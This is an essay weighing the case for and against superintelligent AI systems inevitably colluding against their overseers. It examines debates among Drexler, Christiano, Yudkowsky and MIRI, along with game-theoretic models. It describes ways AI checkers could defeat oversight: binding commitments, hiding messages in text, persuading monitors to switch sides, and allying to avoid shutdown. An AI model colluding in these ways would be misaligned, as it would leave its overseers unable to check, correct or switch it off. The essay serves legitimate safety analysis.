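# Would superintelligent AI systems inevitably collude? The case for and against

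## What robust collusion means and why the question matters

Collusion between AI systems is cooperation among them that the people responsible for them do not want. It matters to AI safety because many plans for controlling very capable systems use one AI system to check another. Suppose an AI system drafts plans too complicated for its engineers to judge. The engineers can ask a second system to look for flaws in each plan, and a third to watch the other two and report anything suspicious. They do not have to trust any of the three systems, as long as the systems do not collude. If the systems do collude, the second can approve a bad plan and the third can accept that verdict. The engineers are then no safer than they were with one untrusted system, and they are worse off if the checks make them feel safer, as they probably would.

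Researchers disagree about whether such checks would still work once the systems were superintelligent (far better than people at most intellectual tasks). Some think the systems would act as a single agent however people tried to divide them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, have replied that this is unproven and that designers have ways to make collusion fail.

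The question matters for multicomponent systems, in which several AI systems have distinct roles. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, sketches one for large tasks. Generative models compete to produce and critique plans. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialized agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the work and report to people. The arrangement doesn't require any single component to be honest, but it does require that the critics, advisers and monitors not cover for the planners.

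Less ambitious safety methods also depend on AI systems not colluding. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that many promising approaches to building safe AI rely on a lack of cooperation between systems. Their examples include adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, and scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. They also call for research into which safety proposals are most vulnerable to collusion.

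Overestimating the risk of collusion is also harmful. Christiano reports in *On heterogeneous objectives* that worries about collusion are fairly common among the people most interested in controlling AI, and that these worries have led some of them to dismiss approaches that otherwise looked promising. That was prudent if the worries are sound, but otherwise the field has rejected some of its better approaches for no good reason.

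### What counts as collusion

Economists and lawyers have long studied collusion among firms without settling on one definition. In their survey, Hammond and colleagues say the word generally means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of somebody else, and that the classic cases also break a law, a rule or an ethical standard. The standard example is firms jointly keeping prices above the competitive level. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion more simply, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This definition does not require secrecy or mention intent. Leaving out intent is probably wise, since it is hard to say what it would mean for a simple trading algorithm to intend anything.

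On this definition, whether behaviour is collusion depends on what people wanted. Two warehouse robots may use much the same ability to agree on which goes through a door first as two AI auditors use to agree on whose errors to overlook, but only the auditors are colluding. The survey contrasts collusion with two failures to cooperate: miscoordination, between agents with the same goal, and conflict, between agents with different goals. Some of the skills that help agents avoid those failures seem likely to make collusion easier.

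Economists also distinguish explicit collusion, which involves communication, from tacit collusion, which does not. Two managers who fix a price by telephone collude explicitly. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may reach the same high price tacitly if each has learned that the other matches every price cut. The distinction is harder to draw with AI systems. Correlated decisions need a shared source of information, but Hammond and colleagues note that this source may be a common cause rather than a message. Two copies of one model share all their training, so they might coordinate without communicating, in which case cutting the channel between them would not stop them.

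The survey's definition is also wider than the economists' because it covers systems that were never rivals. A cartel consists of rivals who have stopped competing, whereas AI systems may have objectives that fit together from the start, in a way that people do not want. An antitrust authority tries to restore competition between the members of a cartel. Where AI systems share an aim, there is no competition to restore, so designers would have to build it in.

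Two borderline cases matter for the evidence. In the first, two AI critics overlook the same error because both learned from the same data. The survey reasonably treats such correlated failures separately from collusion, since neither critic is acting for the other's benefit, but an observer who sees only the two verdicts may be unable to tell the difference. In the second, pricing algorithms push prices up together. The firms that own them may welcome this, while customers and regulators object, so it counts as collusion only if "the people responsible" includes whoever sets the rules of the market. Such pricing cases are good evidence about whether learning systems can reach outcomes that suit them jointly, but weaker evidence about whether an AI auditor would act against the wishes of the people who installed it.

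### Possible, likely by default, inevitable

Arguments about AI collusion tend to slide between three claims that need quite different support.

The most modest claim is that AI systems can collude, which one clear example is enough to establish. Hammond and colleagues collect several examples involving pricing algorithms and language models that hide messages in ordinary text, though they caution that the great majority of existing work is speculative or confined to simple settings.

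A stronger claim is that AI systems will probably collude by default, meaning when developers build and connect them in the ordinary way without specifically trying to prevent collusion. A single example or counterexample can't settle this claim, because it is about how often collusion would occur across arrangements that resemble the ones people will really use. The claim may also hold for only some kinds of system. Christiano is sceptical of the general worry, but he broadly agrees that nobody should combine several goal-directed agents (systems that choose actions for their long-run effect on the world) with conflicting long-term objectives and expect them to check one another. He expects that such agents would end up optimizing some combination of their objectives.

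Robust collusion is collusion that would arise however designers chose, trained and arranged the AI systems. The strongest claim is that such collusion is inevitable. Because this claim covers every design, a single design that prevents collusion would refute it. However, two systems too weak to check work at a superintelligent level would not count, and neither would a pair that could exist in principle but that no developer knows how to train. The claim worth arguing about is therefore that no useful design within developers' reach would prevent collusion.

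The practical advice differs for each claim. If collusion is merely possible, developers should test for it. If it is likely by default, they should distrust an AI auditor until they have evidence that it is trustworthy, and spend money on prevention. They should give up on having AI systems check one another only if collusion is inevitable. An experiment in which two language models collude shows that collusion is possible. It may also support the claim that collusion is likely by default if the set-up was realistic, but it is very weak evidence that collusion is inevitable. A safeguard that works in an experiment on today's models might still fail against superintelligent ones.

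Someone who denies that collusion is inevitable can still think it is hard to prevent, for example because finding a design that prevents it will take years of work. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) has a section titled "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided", where an oracle is a system that only answers questions. The word "readily" adds the claim that prevention is easy, which needs its own defence.

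### A game between two checkers

Much of the later argument uses terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A small example introduces most of them. Systems A and B each draft a plan and review the other's. Each plan contains a hidden flaw that serves its author's objective and harms the people in charge. The author gets 3 points if its flaw goes unreported and none if the reviewer reports it. The designers give a reviewer 1 point for a correct report. Each system chooses whether to report or stay silent without seeing the other's choice. The points are called payoffs. They rank outcomes for a system, which tends to make choices that lead to higher payoffs, but they don't imply that it has feelings or desires. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

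| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A reports** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains a point by reporting, whatever B does. If B is silent, A gets 4 for reporting instead of 3, and if B reports, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B, so both report and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had stayed silent. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. The designers of a system of AI checks want this result, because they are in the prosecutor's position. Most discussions treat it as a misfortune because they take the prisoners' side.

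The only Nash equilibrium in this table is for both systems to report. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, but it offers a joint gain of 2 points each. A joint gain is an outcome that every colluding system prefers to what it would get without colluding. A system that reports when the other had counted on its silence is a defector.

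All this assumes that the systems play the game only once. In a repeated game, each can base its choice on what the other did before. Suppose that both follow the rule "stay silent until the other reports, then report for ever". Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight each gives to the next round relative to the present one. Staying silent throughout is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Reporting now brings 4 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Silence is at least as good whenever δ is 1/3 or more. Collusion is therefore an equilibrium for systems that give the future even moderate weight.

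Collusion is not the only equilibrium, because reporting in every round is still one for any value of δ. The table does not determine which of the two a given pair of systems would reach. The calculation shows that collusion can sustain itself once it is in place, but not whether it would start. Overlooking this gap is one way that arguments slip from "possible" to "inevitable".

A and B can also reach the joint gain in a single round if they can make credible commitments, which are promises that the other side has good reason to believe. If each can bind itself to stay silent if and only if the other does, the two mixed outcomes disappear, leaving a choice between 3 each and 1 each. Human cartels struggle to make such commitments because no court will enforce their agreements. AI systems might find it easier. Hammond and colleagues suggest that advanced systems may be able to use new kinds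 of commitment and mutual transparency, though they add that many of the existing results are still theoretical.

The argument that both will report also depends on A treating B's choice as fixed when making its own. Some decision theorists reject this assumption when the players are very similar. An agent facing a near-copy of itself might conclude that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate with it even in a single round.

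Designers control some of the payoffs. Suppose they raise the bonus for a report from 1 point to 4. Mutual reporting now gives each system 4 points and mutual silence still gives 3, so the systems no longer do better by both staying silent. But each system now gains when the other plants a flaw for it to find, so both would benefit from continuing to plant them. A more thorough remedy is a constant-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The designers might divide a fixed 4 points, giving 2 to each system if both make the same choice and all 4 to a lone reporter. No outcome is then better for both systems than any other, so they can't both gain from repetition or commitment.

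This remedy can fail because the designers' table lists only the outcomes they thought of. If the two systems could tamper with the scoring so that both received 4, the real game would contain a joint gain. Christiano similarly argues that learners playing against each other for opposite rewards never have perfectly opposed objectives, because both might obtain a high payoff by changing the set-up. He still considers nearly opposed objectives a real obstacle to collusion.

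### The dispute in dates

Drexler traces his view to about 1990, when, he recalls, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea of checks and balances among untrustworthy AI systems. The best-known advocate of the opposing view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, who warned that anyone unable to accomplish a goal safely with one AI should not imagine doing it safely with "2 or more AIs". Around 2015, Christiano quoted that remark to reject it and said he had yet to see an explicit argument that collusion would be robust. Drexler claimed in his 2019 report that designers could readily avoid collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems. In a 2022 post, he described many researchers as believing that multiple superintelligent-level systems "would inevitably collude and act as one". Yudkowsky replied in the comments that systems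 much smarter than people would cooperate if they all stood to gain by it, and Drexler answered that dismissing promising approaches required something like a theorem. On 7 January 2025, in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler republished an adapted version of the 2019 section, which calls arguments for inevitable collusion "ill-founded".

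## The informal argument that superintelligent systems will cooperate against people

Yudkowsky's 2022 replies to Drexler are the most compact statement of the case for expecting collusion. He spread the argument over several comments, which can be arranged into six steps.

1. People build a number of AI systems, say twenty, that are all far smarter than they are.
2. None of the twenty wants the outcome that people want.
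3. All twenty would do better by cooperating than by all defecting against one another, so there is a joint gain.
4. Each system can model a range of ways in which the others might think. It can therefore cooperate on a condition, namely that it expects enough cooperation from the rest.
5. People cannot model the systems in this way, so they cannot become party to such a deal.
6. The twenty therefore cooperate with one another and not with people.

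Yudkowsky does not think that clever incentives would change this. Systems much smarter than their designers may find a strategy the designers missed, and he argues that cooperation is an easy one to find.

Step 4 separates this argument from the one-round game between two checkers, in which both systems report. Keep the same payoffs (3 each for mutual silence, 1 each for mutual reports, 4 for a lone reporter and 0 for the other), but suppose that B predicts A's choice correctly with probability a, and then makes the choice it predicted. If A stays silent, its expected score is 3a. If A reports, B also reports with probability a and otherwise stays silent, so A's expected score is a + 4(1 − a) = 4 − 3a. Silence is better for A whenever a is more than 2/3. For example, if B is right nine times out of ten, A's expected score is 2.7 from silence and 1.3 from reporting.

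B needs the same reason to match A, so A must also be able to predict B. It isn't obvious that two systems can predict each other at the same time without getting stuck in a loop, but some programs that read each other's code provably can.

The same calculation shows why step 5 leaves people out. At a = 1/2, which is no better than guessing, cooperation is worth 1.5 points and betrayal 2.5, so a superintelligence gains nothing by dealing honestly with somebody who can only guess at its intentions. But people often make deals with parties they can't predict. A householder who knows nothing about a plumber's character can hold back payment until the tap works. This only helps if the householder can tell whether the tap works, so step 5 is most convincing for work that people can't check, which is also the work they would most want a superintelligence to help with.

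### How two rivals could strike a deal

Earlier the same year, *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, used the example of twenty superintelligences with different goals. Yudkowsky called it a "natural and obvious equilibrium" for them to cooperate with each other and not with humanity. But a game can have more than one equilibrium, and permanent reporting was also an equilibrium of the repeated checkers' game. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also requires that very capable systems would reach the equilibrium they all prefer. That is plausible if the systems can talk freely, but less clear if they can't.

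*AGI ruin* also gives an example of one AI checking another. An AI that secretly wants as many staples as possible designs nanosystems, machines built at the scale of molecules. A second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the designs for danger. The designer commits to give half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. It doesn't have to know that the checker wants paperclips, because half the universe is useful for almost any purpose. The checker has to verify that the commitment binds the designer, and Yudkowsky thinks a human-level mind couldn't do this.

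This version relies on logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent considers what its choice implies about agents that reason as it does. Without such a theory, it is hard to see why the designer would keep its word once the checker had approved the design. Yudkowsky therefore offers a simpler version for readers who prefer not to rely on it. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and a sufficiently capable checker can see from the code that this new system would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker then only has to approve the design.

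The simpler version avoids the decision theory but requires a lot of engineering. The designer must write a superintelligence that will keep to its terms, and people failed to solve much the same problem when they built the designer. The designer must also hide the code where only the checker will find it, and people must then build whatever the checker approves. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that it is reasonable to expect this of a superintelligence. He hedges the general conclusion, writing that sufficiently intelligent agents can "probably" behave as a single agent once they can reason about each other's code.

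### Why the systems need not share goals

Yudkowsky's only condition is that the AI systems' utility functions are not exact opposites, or something equally unusual. The systems need not be loyal to one another or want similar things. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how strongly an agent prefers it. Another commenter, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, gave the example of two systems that people might soon switch off. The systems can get rid of the people and toss a coin for control of the universe, or do nothing and risk being shut down together. The table shows how much one of the systems, A, values each outcome.

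| Outcome | A and B have unrelated goals | A and B have exactly opposed goals |
|---|---|---|
| A gets control | 1 | 1 |
| B gets control | 0 | −1 |
| People shut both down | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip for control | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 |

If the goals are unrelated, A doesn't care whether B fills the universe with staples or nobody does anything with it. A therefore prefers the coin flip to shutdown, because only the coin flip gives it a chance of getting what it wants. A would prefer any chance above zero to certain shutdown, so the coin doesn't have to be fair. If the goals are exactly opposed, B's victory would be as bad for A as A's own victory would be good, so A is indifferent between a fair coin flip and shutdown.

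Exact opposition is a special case. If A valued B's victory at −0.9 instead of −1, the coin flip would be worth 0.05 to A, and both systems could again gain from a deal. But people could easily offer A more than that to report the plot. Suppose the plot would succeed with probability s and failure means shutdown, while a system that reports the plot stays switched on and receives a reward worth h to it. If the systems have unrelated goals, joining is worth s/2 to A, so A does better by reporting if h is more than s/2. The coin-flip example therefore shows that the two systems prefer a deal to being shut down. Whether they would prefer it to everything people could offer an informer depends on h and s, which the example leaves out.

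A sceptical commenter in the same thread argued that two systems with long-term plans to rebuild the galaxy in different ways are rivals, so one must eventually lose everything to the other, and any alliance between them lasts only until one is strong enough to break it. The defender of the coin flip replied that the game is not constant-sum, because the payoffs add up to 1 if either system wins and to 0 if neither does, and rescaling them cannot make those totals equal. The defender added that war could use up resources both systems wanted, and that they might both be content with less than everything. The defender was right about the arithmetic. The sceptic then argued instead that an outcome in which neither system wins is very unlikely, which amounts to denying that people could still switch both off. But if people can no longer do that, they also have much less to offer an informer.

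Another participant asked why designers couldn't give some systems the goal of attacking the others' work. Yudkowsky allowed that if two AIs had exactly opposite utility functions, at least one of them might have an incentive to defect, but he thought making such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods provide. The sceptic answered that reversing a goal is mathematically trivial, since one can train one system to maximize paperclips and another to minimize them. That seems to me to confuse the training reward with the system's goal. Engineers can easily reverse the sign of the reward, but they have no guarantee that the resulting system wants exactly what the reward measures.

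### Rewards for informers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked with the communications team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of its pages, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, says that AIs smart enough to matter would "likely collude". It compares setting AIs to oversee each other to a city of sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, which suits the children, who use a chest of treasure to pay anyone who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to last only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

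In terms of the sum above, they are saying that h depends on whether people will still be able to provide the reward, so a system that expects a successful revolt will discount it heavily. The supplement adds that s/2 could be very large. If the AIs' task is to help people build a superintelligence that does what people want, success would end the helpers' last chance at the resources of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the helpers to look hardest for ways to collude as that work nears completion.

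They also see a dilemma in choosing the monitors. A monitor must be clever enough to understand every trick the monitored systems might use, but not so clever that people have to worry about the monitor itself. This difficulty is serious but may not be fatal. It is often easier to recognise a flaw than to avoid making one, and a monitor that knows a lot about one kind of flaw might be quite limited in other ways.

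A companion page, MIRI's *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, describes three ways AIs might come to trust each other. They might inspect each other's minds. If that proved too hard, they might redesign themselves to make their trustworthiness easy to see, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI to represent them both. People could not take part, because they could neither propose a trustworthy design of their own nor tell an honest proposal from a dishonest one.

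Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI that robbed people would not lose its reputation among other AIs, just as a man who takes eggs from a hen does not become known as a thief among his neighbours. They then imagine a city whose laws give mice authority over its human inhabitants. They argue that nobody could say when or how this arrangement would end, but one could safely predict that the mice would not stay in charge.

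These comparisons help explain why the conclusion seems obvious to many people, but they are weaker evidence about any particular design. Sociopaths in a city remember past events, can meet one another and want power for themselves. Drexler's main reply is that designers can build systems that do their jobs very well without any of these features.

Yudkowsky and Soares call it a "hard call" whether there will be one dominant AI or many comparable ones. In MIRI's *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, they maintain that it hardly matters whether one AI or many carry out a plan at humanity's expense. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on futures in which many AIs of similar power coexist for a long time, notes that forecasts have commonly assumed a single winner. It cites the recent example of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which the leading American AI either takes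 over by itself or joins with its Chinese rival to split the world. If AIs can strike deals as easily as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a future with many AIs could fairly quickly become one with a single dominant coalition.

### A version without code inspection or special decision theories

Mind-reading and logical commitments make the argument sound exotic, and some people who accept its conclusion regard them as a distraction. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post that was in circulation by December 2023, calls both mechanisms plausible but "totally unnecessary". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and a misaligned system is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended.)

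The post's own explanation is bandwidth, or how much the parties can communicate in a given time. Systems of similar ability can exchange proposals with each other much faster than they can with people, so each has many chances to improve its terms before people have one. Repeated bargaining then moves the outcome towards what suits the systems doing the bargaining. This can happen even if no system likes or trusts the others more than it does people.

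The post illustrates this with a tribe visited by two industrial nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation help against the other in return for protection. But the two nations' representatives meet far more often with each other than with the tribe, and share a history that the tribe doesn't know. Each nation uses the tribe's offer to bargain with its rival, which can then make a better offer. The nations end up dividing the territory between them. A footnote applies the point to AI: a promise of two extra paperclips for good work may be attractive, but it is small compared with the extra star a system could gain by covering for a colleague.

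The argument is more persuasive because it requires neither proofs about code nor perfect prediction. But it does require a channel through which the AI systems can bargain, and designers have some control over that. One commenter objected that engineers usually run software as a service that reads a request, produces an answer and keeps no memory of either, which would leave little room for a long negotiation. The post partly addresses this objection by suggesting that superintelligences could hide messages in ordinary text or code. It also suggests that if people set another AI to find and report such messages, the first one it found might persuade it to change sides.

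The critic who had called the universe a zero-sum prize, or someone with very similar views, also disputed the history, arguing that the colonial powers fought each other constantly, that native peoples took sides in those wars, and that their choice of ally mattered. The Cherokee, for instance, did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The post's defender asked how often the colonised had ended up better off for playing one power against another, and the critic did not claim that they generally had. Both sides seem to me partly right. Rivalry among the powerful lasted for centuries, which counts against the idea that they inevitably act as one, but it usually did little to protect the weak. An AI auditor that refuses to collude with a planner may therefore still be no use to people if it refuses because it wants the prize for itself.

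### People as one more possible ally

The sceptic's main objection was to step 6. If twenty AIs have unrelated goals, they have no more in common with one another than with humanity. Suppose people and two AIs each have some power. Other things being equal, people are as likely to ally with the first AI against the second as the two AIs are to ally against people. Expecting the AIs to side together requires a further assumption about what makes people different.

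The sceptic also argued that the odds might even favour people. Developers will be trying to give AI systems acceptable goals, and it would be surprising if all twenty attempts failed completely. Systems that care about people to some extent would have a basis for working together that the others lack, and where their errors differed, those errors might cancel out. If two systems both wanted to keep people alive, but one wanted to abolish their pleasures and the other to increase them, a natural compromise would be to keep people alive and leave their pleasures alone. The sceptic compared the result to the Second World War, in which the democracies formed the firmer alliance and only need held the Axis powers together.

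Yudkowsky's reply to the objection goes back to step 5. He argued that people, unlike the AIs, can't model the AIs well enough to join a deal. If they could, he added, they wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of many systems, because they could negotiate with one or, better still, build one that they knew would cooperate. This is a good reply to the hope for a formal treaty with superintelligences whose goals have nothing to do with ours. It is less effective against the suggestion that some systems might care about people a little, because such a system would have a reason to protect people even if they could offer it nothing and understood none of its thoughts.

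Other participants questioned the history, noting that the Soviet Union did much of the fighting that defeated Germany and that democracies readily trade with autocracies when it benefits them. One pointed out that conflict is wasteful, so the two camps of AIs might prefer to reach a settlement. Another still pictured the twenty systems killing everybody at once and dividing the universe, the only difference being that people might have approved of some small part of what followed.

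In the supplement to the 2025 book, MIRI holds that coordinating AIs would leave nothing for humans "unless one of them already cares about us". The sceptic's argument is about that exception, so the two sides disagree mainly about how likely it is that at least one system cares. Suppose each of twenty systems had a 10% chance of caring enough to matter. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If developers trained all twenty in much the same way, so that they all succeeded or failed together, the probability would stay near 10%. Today's leading models share many of their methods and much of their data, so I would put little weight on the higher figure. Even if one system did care, it might lose to the other nineteen.

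The sceptic thought a coalition of partly aligned systems might let humanity survive with some power, though how much could vary. The sceptic had little confidence that people would stay in charge and use the AIs as services, which is closer to what Drexler has in mind. The sceptic also granted that if the systems were vastly better than people at modelling one another, people would probably have little power left to bring to an alliance.

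### Yudkowsky's concession and a view in between

Drexler had demanded something like a theorem, and Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect anyone to produce a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences includes one that would defect against the rest, though he doubted that its defection would help humanity much. In the same sense, he wrote, there is a possible superintelligence that firmly believes 222 + 222 = 555. He cared about which systems developers could actually produce in the time they have left by training large neural networks, whose workings nobody understands.

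Here he gives up the claim that every possible design would lead to collusion, but he still claims that no useful design within developers' reach would prevent it. That is a prediction about engineering, so evidence about training methods bears on it more directly than game theory does. He also said he could believe in relatively weak AIs that fail to cooperate with one another, but asked what people could do with them to stop stronger ones from destroying the world about six months later.

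Yudkowsky had a separate objection that would apply even if the AIs never colluded. Systems that look for each other's deceptions must think about minds, adversaries and how to deceive. He would rather build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds at all. He expected that to fail too, but thought it much safer.

A commenter in a discussion of the "open agency architecture", a proposal for building safe AI out of many separate components, takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Drexler's. The commenter agrees with Drexler that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks that this takes careful design and large ensembles of systems. For two players with no such constraints, as when two AIs debate in front of a human judge, the commenter agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion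 to approach 1 as the systems become more capable.

Having more systems could make collusion harder, because a single informer may be enough to expose a plot. If each of twenty systems had an independent 95% chance of joining, all twenty would join only about 36% of the time, compared with about 90% for two systems. But if the systems reason so similarly that they all make the same choice, they would all join 95% of the time, however many there are. Adding systems therefore does little to prevent collusion unless they also differ from one another.

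The comment also recommends a division of labour in which collusion would achieve less. Some search procedures use guesses to decide where to look first and a fixed rule to determine whether an answer is correct. Branch and bound, for example, splits a problem into parts and discards any part that provably cannot contain the best solution. If AI systems supply only the guesses, bad guesses can slow the search but can't make a wrong answer pass. The systems might still be able to steer the search towards one of several answers that all satisfy the rule, so people would have to write a rule that excludes the dangerous ones.

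## Christiano's analysis of systems built from different objectives

Christiano wrote *On heterogeneous objectives* in response to Yudkowsky's warning against using several AIs to do what nobody could do safely with one. He defends systems with heterogeneous objectives, in which engineers optimize different parts for different things. They optimize a part by searching through many versions of it for one that scores well on some measure. No single measure covers the whole system, and its overall purpose exists only in the programmers' minds.

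His simplest example is a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that might learn to produce realistic pictures of faces. The generator scores well when the discriminator takes its pictures for real photographs, and the discriminator scores well when it tells the two apart. Suppose that a certain kind of face makes up a share p of the photographs and a share q of the generator's pictures, and that the discriminator sees equal numbers of each. The best possible discriminator gives such a face a probability of p/(p + q) of being real. At the game's equilibrium, q equals p for every kind of face, so the discriminator can only guess and the generator's pictures are as varied as the photographs. Practical networks don't reach this equilibrium. Christiano can describe what they do only in terms of the game's rules, as producing samples that the system can't distinguish from its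 training data.

Self-driving cars are a more familiar example. They have separate components for vision, control and route planning, each with its own measure of success, and nobody has a precise definition of driving well.

Christiano argues that engineers can't optimize every part for what people really want, because nobody can turn that into feedback that would train a machine learning system. He isn't troubled that engineers can't say exactly what the whole system optimizes, since they can't say this about an operating system or a search engine either. When engineers use formal methods, they usually prove that a system has particular properties, such as never failing in certain ways.

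### The cookie game

Christiano considers collusion the most principled reason to distrust such systems, and he illustrates it with a game. Two agents, A and B, each try to maximize their long-run reward. Every day, each has a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth +1. If the other agent interferes, the theft fails, the thief gets −2 and the other agent gets +1. The table gives the day's total payoffs if both agents try to steal, with A's first.

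| | B lets A steal | B stops A |
|---|---|---|
| **A lets B steal** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **A stops B** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent always gets an extra point for stopping a theft. An agent that expects to be stopped does better by not stealing, since it gets 0 instead of −2. So it seems that no cookies will be stolen and both agents will get 0. But both would prefer the top-left cell, where they steal unhindered and get 1 each.

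Christiano goes through the ways in which the agents might get there, supposing each time that the designers have blocked the previous route.

1. Each agent commits to stop the other's theft if and only if the other stops its own. Both have a strong incentive to find a way of doing this.
2. If they can't make commitments but meet every day, repetition can sustain mutual tolerance, as it could sustain silence between the two checkers, provided that they care enough about later days.
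3. If they meet only once but can inspect each other's reasoning, an agent can bind itself by adopting a false belief or changing its own policy. For example, an agent that has come to believe that interfering is worthless won't interfere.
4. If they can't inspect each other, they may achieve the same by talking, provided that lying takes at least a little extra mental work. Any observation that one agent makes of the other could serve as a channel.
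5. Without any channel, they may still coordinate by knowing how each other thinks. Suppose training favours whichever complete rule of behaviour earns the most for an agent that has it. A rule of tolerating thefts by agents that reason alike could then beat a rule of always interfering. Training that judges each decision by its own consequences would not favour tolerance in this way.
6. Agents that get past all these tests might still steal if they favour simple explanations of what they observe and one of them can simulate the other. Christiano doesn't spell this route out. Presumably an agent that suspects it is inside a simulation has a reason to please whoever is running it.

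He doesn't know whether there are more routes. The general worry is that the two agents can gain by working together, and the designers are only putting obstacles in their way. Christiano compares this to a system that wants a cookie but can't jump high enough to reach it. To be confident that it will never get the cookie, designers would have to think of every tactic it might try. On this view, engineers who optimize one part of a system for X and another for Y should assume that the whole will end up optimizing some compromise between X and Y. Changing the arrangement might produce a different compromise, but it would never produce the result the engineers intended.

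### Optimizing actions instead of outcomes

Christiano replies that designers needn't make agents choose actions based on all their future consequences, as the cookie agents do when they consider how the other agent will behave tomorrow. He would instead optimize each action for how highly people rate it at the time. People can consider long-run effects in their ratings, but the training doesn't otherwise reward an action for its later effects.

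He calls agents of this kind act-based. In *Act based agents*, a page he wrote for Arbital, a site about mathematics and AI alignment, he describes them as serving their users' short-term preferences. He lists three kinds: agents that take the action the user would most approve of, agents that imitate what the user would tell them to do, and agents that learn the user's preferences about the task at hand. As he explains in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the first kind estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

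For example, suppose a reviewer reads a plan x and gives a verdict f(x), where f is the rule it has learned. A loss ℓ(f(x), x) measures how bad the verdict is. The reviewer could reduce its losses by judging plans better, or by causing planners to send it plans that are easier to judge. *On heterogeneous objectives* examines whether training will push the reviewer towards influencing the planners. If training does so by default, designers have the same problem as in the cookie game and must try to close every channel of influence.

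The usual training method for neural networks is stochastic gradient descent. Each round computes how small changes to f would have altered the loss on an input, then changes f slightly to reduce that loss. It does not compute how changing f would have altered that input or later inputs.

For this method Christiano cites a regret bound, a guarantee that a learner does nearly as well, over the inputs it actually receives, as the best fixed alternative. Let fᵢ be the learner's rule in round i, xᵢ its input in that round, and f′ any fixed rule it could have used instead. Then over T rounds

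∑ ℓ(fᵢ(xᵢ), xᵢ) ≤ ∑ ℓ(f′(xᵢ), xᵢ) + R(T), where R(T)/T approaches 0 as T grows.

In words, the learner's total loss is at most that of any fixed rule on the same inputs, plus a regret term whose average per round shrinks towards nothing. (The post has "at least as large" where it needs "at most", since ℓ is a loss and lower is better.)

The proof is short when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, as a function of the numbers that define f. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point. Let D be the starting distance between the learner's point and that of f′, G the steepest slope of the loss, and η the step size. In a round where the learner does worse than f′ by an amount c, the squared distance between the two points falls by at least 2ηc − η²G². It starts at D² and can't go below zero, so the total shortfall over T rounds is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. Choosing η = D/(G√T) makes this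 bound DG√T. If D and G are both 1, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, or 0.01 a round.

The bound holds regardless of where the inputs come from, even if another agent chooses them in response to everything the learner has done so far.

Suppose that agent A lets B steal for 1,000 days because B lets A steal too. A earns 1,000 points from its own thefts. But a rule of stealing and also stopping B would have earned 2,000 if B had behaved the same way. A's regret grows by a point every day, which violates the bound. Suppose instead that A stops B on the first day, and that neither can steal successfully after that, so both stop trying. A earns 2 points on the first day and nothing afterwards. It has no regret, because on the later days there were no thefts to stop and any attempt to steal would have failed.

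An agent that planned ahead would prefer the 1,000 points. A learner that satisfies the bound ends up with about 2, because the bound compares it with a rival that benefits from B's tolerance, even though B would never have tolerated that rival. Such a learner therefore stops the theft even when doing so leaves it worse off later, and designers don't have to block every way of making a deal.

### What the bound does not show

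Christiano acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show whether anything is optimizing the inputs. It implies only that the learner won't give up performance on its own task to influence them. Other optimizers in the system can still influence the learner. For example, a planner could discover which flaws a reviewer tends to miss and produce more of them. He thinks any software has this weakness and doesn't blame the reviewer's training in particular. That is fair, but people who rely on the reviewer are still exposed to the flaws it misses.

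The bound also limits only total regret, so a reviewer whose regret over T plans is √T could pass a thousand flawed plans out of a million, and one might be enough for a disaster. The reviewer only has to match the best rule it could have learned, so it may miss flaws that none of those rules would catch. Training also requires the right losses. The designers of the cookie game can reward every interference, but people who train a reviewer of superintelligent plans may not know which plans were flawed.

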